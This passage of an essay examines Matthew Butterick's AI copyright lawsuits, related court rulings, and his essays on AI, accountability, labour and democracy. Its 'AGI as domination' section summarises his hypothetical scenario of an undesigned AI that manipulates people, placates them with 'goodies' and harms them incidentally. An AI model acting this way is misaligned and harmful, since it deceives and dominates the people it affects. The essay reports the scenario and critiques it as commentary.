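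Chhabria thought a third argument was much better. A model trained on books could help people produce endless competing books that dilute the market for human writing, even if they don't copy a sentence. Established authors might not suffer, but the new books could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", he wrote, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge*. He criticized the authors because they "never so much as mentioned it in their complaint", or in their own motion for judgment. They raised the argument late and offered no meaningful evidence, while Meta pointed to the lack of proof that Llama had reduced anyone's sales. Chhabria admitted that his conclusion "may be in significant tension with reality", Legal Newsline reported, but he had to decide on the record in front of him.

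The omission is striking because Butterick had publicly made a version of this argument since January 2023. On his website he warned of a flooded market, he told Lawyerist that substitution was the red line, and in his web-scraping post he described a chatbot that takes an author's readers without plagiarising. He wasn't solely responsible for the case, since *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) lists him on its cover among lawyers from several firms. Still, his team had the right theory but didn't gather the sales data, surveys or expert analysis to prove it. Part of the trouble may have been that he usually spoke of "infringing" output, whereas Chhabria's theory covers books that don't infringe any copyright.

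Chhabria expected authors to win often in future cases with better evidence. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) points out that these remarks were dicta, comments unnecessary to the decision, which don't bind other judges. The defeat applies only to the thirteen authors because Chhabria hadn't certified a class, so others can still sue Meta.

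### What other courts have decided

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, William Alsup, another federal judge in San Francisco, had reached a similar result for different reasons in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He saw no more harm in a model that helps people write competing books than in teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the analogy because no schoolchild can produce countless books at almost no cost. Butterick has a similar disagreement with people who tell him that models merely learn.

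Alsup held that training was fair use but that Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). The court was therefore more receptive to Butterick's complaint about works that are merely reachable online than to his complaint about training, although the case was not his. Chhabria, however, found Meta's training fair even though Meta also took its books from shadow libraries.

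The best appellate news for Butterick came on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, to train a rival research tool. Madigan (2026) titled his piece *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, though he was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Ross's product was a kind of search engine. It answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross's loss supports Butterick's emphasis on substitutes but weakens his simpler contrast between tools that point to existing material and tools that generate new material. The court also distinguished Ross's tool from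 generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide Butterick's cases.

The theory of market dilution was still unsettled at the end of September 2026, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*, and Williams's survey in November found no settled answer on training either. The authors suing Meta in *Kadrey* also accuse it of distributing pirated books to others over the peer-to-peer networks it used to download them. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Chhabria has rebuked the authors' lawyers for delay and plans to take up that claim in early 2027.

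## How did his case against AI widen from copyright to democracy?

Butterick's lawsuits can deal only with what AI companies copied. On his blog, he gradually took up a broader complaint about the power AI gives its owners. In April 2023 he warned that businesses would use AI to escape the law. About a year later he imagined a machine that controls people without being intelligent. By June 2026 he thought AI could end liberal democracy without breaking any law or malfunctioning.

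### Escaping the law through machines

*Will AI obliterate the rule of law?* starts with the law professor James Grimmelmann's 2016 argument that copyright law largely ignores robots. A scholar whose computer skims a million books may owe nothing, while one who reads a few closely has to pay for them. Grimmelmann thought this would encourage people to hand their reading over to machines. Butterick asked what would happen when people could hand over everything else.

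He called the result "human-behavior laundering", by analogy with money laundering. The legal system can question people about what they did and punish them if they broke the rules. A company that leaves a decision to AI can deny that anyone made it, and there is no memo giving the reasons. Butterick predicted that businesses would choose AI to avoid accountability, even if its decisions were no better than a person's. In his example, a health insurer uses AI to "kill off" its least profitable customers. Its competitors would feel pressure to do the same, and he asked readers to imagine this happening in every industry within three years.

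This overstates the gap in the law. Software can't be guilty of anything, but the insurer that uses it can, and US lenders must already give rejected applicants specific reasons. AI does make wrongdoing harder to prove. A patient may never learn that the insurer's system turns down expensive patients more often, and the system's developers may be unable to explain a particular refusal. Butterick also mentioned automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

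He proposed two remedies. Companies would disclose their training data, much as food makers print nutrition labels, and customers could ask for a person to review their loan application, résumé or medical record. He compared the second to an air passenger's right to choose a patdown over the metal detector. But a reviewer who has seen the machine's decision may repeat it because of the automation bias Butterick had just described. Disclosure would help the insurer's patients less than it would help authors, who could find out whether a company had copied their books.

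### AGI as domination

Butterick probably wrote the next essay, *Domination*, in 2024. It cites an article on the Pentagon and Silicon Valley that was the March 2024 cover story of Harper's Magazine, according to California Sun Podcast (2024).

Butterick was answering a congressman who had said that AI's dangers didn't include an army of evil robots. This was probably Jay Obernolte, who led a House task force on AI and made nearly the same remark in the Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Butterick agreed about the robots but wasn't reassured. He called it the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer system in the Terminator films, to judge AI by film plots, which writers choose because they are exciting. He argued that a hostile machine wouldn't need to build robot soldiers because it could choose targets for human ones, which he thought AI was already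 doing.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks. Butterick defined it as "any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans". He borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and that gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. Butterick added that if a gorilla ten million years ago had been asked to describe a future human in gorilla terms, it would have missed the most important things. He suspected that people make the same mistake when they picture AGI as a smarter human.

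He expected this AGI to have five traits:

- It would emerge without anyone having designed it.
- It would use the simplest means available, which probably meant manipulating people.
- It would cause no obvious trouble for a long time, and would reduce resistance by providing "goodies".
- It would probably be "brutally stupid", so people would underestimate it.
- It would harm people incidentally, with no more feeling than a tornado has for a house.

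An advertising network that had got out of control might fit the description.

Butterick is right that a system can do great harm without being intelligent or hostile. But his definition makes AGI almost impossible to recognise until it has taken control. He predicts a long period without symptoms, which we would also see if he were wrong. He presented the traits as a thought experiment and admitted that he wasn't a cognitive scientist. The essay is more useful where he lists catastrophes that would leave everyone alive, including the serious damage to politics and the economy that became his subject in 2026.

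### How useful AI could damage democracy

In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick takes his main idea from Langdon Winner, a political theorist who argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that technologies aren't neutral tools. Some require a particular arrangement of power, as nobody can responsibly keep an atom bomb without a strict chain of command. Others strongly favour one. Butterick's example of the second kind is a mechanical tomato harvester that the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. It was very productive but expensive, and growers who couldn't afford it couldn't compete. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared because the machine worked.

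Winner himself put the harvester among cases where people's choices about a machine settled who gained and who lost, not among inherently political technologies. A society that wants atom bombs has to accept the chain of command, but growers could have shared harvesters, or the university could have designed a cheaper one. If AI resembles the harvester, its political effects may depend on who owns it and on what terms.

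Butterick says that the big AI companies, which he calls "Big AI", are mainly selling a way to replace workers. He quotes their chief executives, one of whom said that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop". Investors expect extraordinary returns on AI capital spending, which is estimated at $700 billion for 2026. When one technology company laid off 40% of its employees early that year and credited AI, its shares rose nearly 25%. Employers therefore have a reason to cut jobs before anyone knows whether AI can do the work. Butterick asks whether the new jobs that some people expect to replace the old ones will pay as well, and who will cover the cost of retraining. He quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey's warning that the short run "can be a lifetime".

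He then grants the companies' most optimistic forecast, that AI will raise living standards for nearly everyone, but someone would still have to deliver the benefits. Prices could fall, but AI can make films free more easily than food or healthcare. The government could tax the companies and spend the money, but Butterick thinks the companies would never agree to it. He expects them to supply the benefits directly, as employers did in late nineteenth-century company towns, and calls this arrangement the "goodies economy".

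An accountant who has lost her job to AI might live on a monthly payment from an AI company. The company could end the payment because she had criticised it, whereas the First Amendment would stop officials from ending a state payment because she had criticised the government. She couldn't threaten to strike, since nobody would need her labour. She could still vote, but she might well vote to protect the company from regulators because she depended on it for her income. Butterick argues that workers after the Gilded Age gained ground because industry needed their labour and politicians needed their votes. People in the accountant's position would have only their votes.

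He thinks most employers would lose too. A law firm that replaces its lawyers with an AI company's product saves money at first, but its competitors can buy the same product, and soon none of them has anything distinctive to sell. He expects large firms to merge until only a handful remain, all relying on the AI companies.

### What changed after 2023

Butterick's view of job losses changed most. In 2023 he set them aside as something that happens "during every wave of technological change". In 2026 he attributed much the same view to other people, without mentioning that he had held it himself, and replied that AI's labour replacement is "unprecedented". He said it affects a wider variety of tasks than earlier machines did, falls heavily on highly educated workers, and follows 50 years of weak wage growth.

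The remedy he wanted also changed. In 2023, a company could have met his main objection by licensing all its training data. By the reasoning of the 2026 essay, that company could do just as much damage, because a licensed model can replace an accountant as well as an unlicensed one. The essay hardly mentions copyright. In it, he asks readers to vote for people who take their rights seriously and says he supports organised labour.

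His distrust of concentrated power didn't change. In 2023 he had already accused "the wealthy & powerful" of trying to put AI above the law, and compared them to authoritarians. In the 2026 essay, companies hand out goodies for much the same purpose as the machine in *Domination*, which used them to keep people docile. He had also worried about successful products from the start, forecasting that Copilot would draw programmers away from open-source communities. His fear, first expressed for programmers and artists, extends to most workers in the 2026 essay.

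### The wage figures

Much of the 2026 argument rests on the claim that AI will speed up trends that are already under way, and weak wage growth is the most important of them. Butterick writes that productivity has grown 74.4% since 1973 and wages only 9.2%. If wages had kept up, he says, they would be "more than double". His own figures give a smaller number:

1.744 ÷ 1.092 ≈ 1.60

Wages would be about 60% higher.

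The figures are also out of date. They match a table in *Since 1979, productivity has risen eight times faster than pay*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. The table stops in 2013 and covers the hourly pay and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the workforce. Newer data from the Economic Policy Institute (2026) imply that productivity rose roughly another 17% between 2013 and 2024, to about twice its 1973 level. So Butterick may have meant that wages should be double what they were in 1973. Most readers will think he means double what they are now, and that claim would be wrong. The American Federation of Teachers' *Wages, Inequality, and the Roots of America’s Affordability Crisis* puts the shortfall since 1979 at 43%, or almost $23,000 a year for a full-time worker on the median wage.

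Researchers on the right deny there is much of a gap. The Heritage Foundation's *Workers’ Compensation* finds that average pay, including benefits, has almost kept pace with productivity since 1973. The Manhattan Institute reports the same for 1973 to 2007.

| Source | Whose pay | Period | Growth in pay | Growth in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Policy Institute | Production and nonsupervisory workers | 1973–2013 | 9.2% | 74.4% |
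| Economic Policy Institute | Median worker | 1973–2014 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| Heritage Foundation | Average employee | From 1973 | 78% | 81% |

Part of the disagreement is about how to adjust for inflation. *Total Worker Compensation and Productivity since 1973* (de Rugy and Rachmat, 2016) uses Heritage's data to show that average hourly wages rose only 10% when adjusted for consumer prices. The 78% figure includes benefits, covers more employees and uses a price index for what businesses produce. The consumer price index is closer to what workers can buy, and the business price index is closer to what employers can afford to pay.

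The other issue is whose pay to count. If a company gives its director a raise of $1 million and its 100 other employees nothing, average pay rises by almost $10,000 while typical pay stays the same. Typical pay is the better measure for Butterick because he is worried about ordinary workers' leverage. But the averages suggest that a good deal of the missing money went to highly paid employees, which counts against his statement that it went mostly to business owners. His broader point about concentration has firmer support. Congressional Budget Office figures in Fortune (2026) show that the top 1% of households doubled their share of income between 1979 and 2022, from 7% to 14%, even after taxes and government transfers.

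### Is AI replacing workers yet?

In June 2026 Butterick wrote that AI had so far "delivered middling results". That was too dismissive, at least for programming, where AI tools had improved rapidly since he first tested Copilot.

Rapid progress helps Butterick's case, because AI is a more convincing threat to jobs if it can really do the work. The phrase "middling results" was awkward in an essay about mass unemployment, and he got round it by suggesting that AI only has to satisfy executives' ideas of what work looks like.

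The mass unemployment hasn't arrived. Butterick considers what would happen if unemployment reached 30%, higher than the United States reached even in the Great Depression. The country is nowhere near that rate. But he predicts gradual damage, so this doesn't refute him.

The long-run fall in labour's share of income in the United States is better evidence for Butterick. It is hard to reconcile with the Manhattan Institute's older claim that workers receive the same portion as they always have. But the fall doesn't show that AI is responsible, since the gap between productivity and typical pay opened decades before chatbots.

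### Oil, taxes and cheap models

Few people seem to have published responses to the essay. The blogger Jason Kottke recommended it in *On Inherent AI Risk*, quoting it at length and raising no objections. Two people submitted Butterick's essay to Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, but neither submission had any comments in mid-June. The essay's weak points are easiest to find in its comparison with oil.

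No country yet has an economy built on AI, so Butterick looks at petrostates, countries whose wealth is concentrated in oil or gas. Economists say these countries are prone to a "resource curse", in which oil draws workers and investment away from other industries, and the people who control it can use the money to stay in power. A government that lives on oil revenue also needs less tax from its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. The Gulf monarchies give their citizens housing, healthcare and public-sector jobs, but no democratic say.

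Those countries were never liberal democracies, so Butterick adds Venezuela, which was one from 1958 to the 1990s. Hugo Chávez won the 1998 election, put loyalists in charge of the national oil company and spent its revenue on social programmes. He then used his popularity to end term limits and take control of the courts. Oil prices fell in 2014, and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, established a dictatorship in the crisis that followed. But Venezuela had also depended on oil throughout its decades as a democracy, so oil can't be the whole explanation.

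Norway is a harder case for his argument. It discovered oil in the 1960s, and since 1990 it has put surplus revenue into a public fund that now holds over $2 trillion. Butterick argues that the money has made Norway's government less disciplined and contributed to high dropout and unemployment rates. Even if he is right, Norway is still what he calls "a robust liberal democracy". He is more persuasive when he says the United States would struggle to copy Norway's 50 years of careful preparation.

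The analogy also fails because the money goes to different parties. A petrostate's government collects the oil revenue and can manage without taxpayers, whereas in the goodies economy AI companies collect the profits and the government loses much of its income. By Butterick's figures, income taxes and other payroll taxes supplied 84% of US federal revenue in 2023. A government that lost a large part of that would have a strong reason to tax the AI companies.

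Butterick calls it "inconceivable" that the companies would consent to high taxes, but a tax doesn't need the taxpayer's consent. Voters who had lost their jobs could elect a Congress that imposed one, and the accountant would then receive her payment under public law, with the constitutional protection she lacks in his scenario. The Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) attributes the weak growth of typical pay to policy choices, which implies that different choices could help. Butterick's best reply is that the companies would already have too much influence over Congress. That may be true, but he would need evidence about lobbying and elections to show it, because it doesn't follow merely from AI working as intended. A government that relied on a few companies for its tax income might also be reluctant to regulate them, a danger he raises only about government shareholdings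 in AI companies.

Competition is a problem for another part of Butterick's case. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI companies will make the enormous profits they would need to support millions of people. But his own account of law firms explains why they might not, because when everyone can produce the same thing, its price falls. The same may be happening with AI models. The cost of getting a given level of performance from a model has fallen steeply, and Airbnb already uses a Chinese model that anyone can download. A business or public agency that disliked one company's terms could run such a model on its own computers.

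Cheap models make company towns less likely, but a free model can replace the accountant as completely as an expensive one. The savings would go to her employer or its customers, and she would still have lost the bargaining power that came from doing work other people needed.
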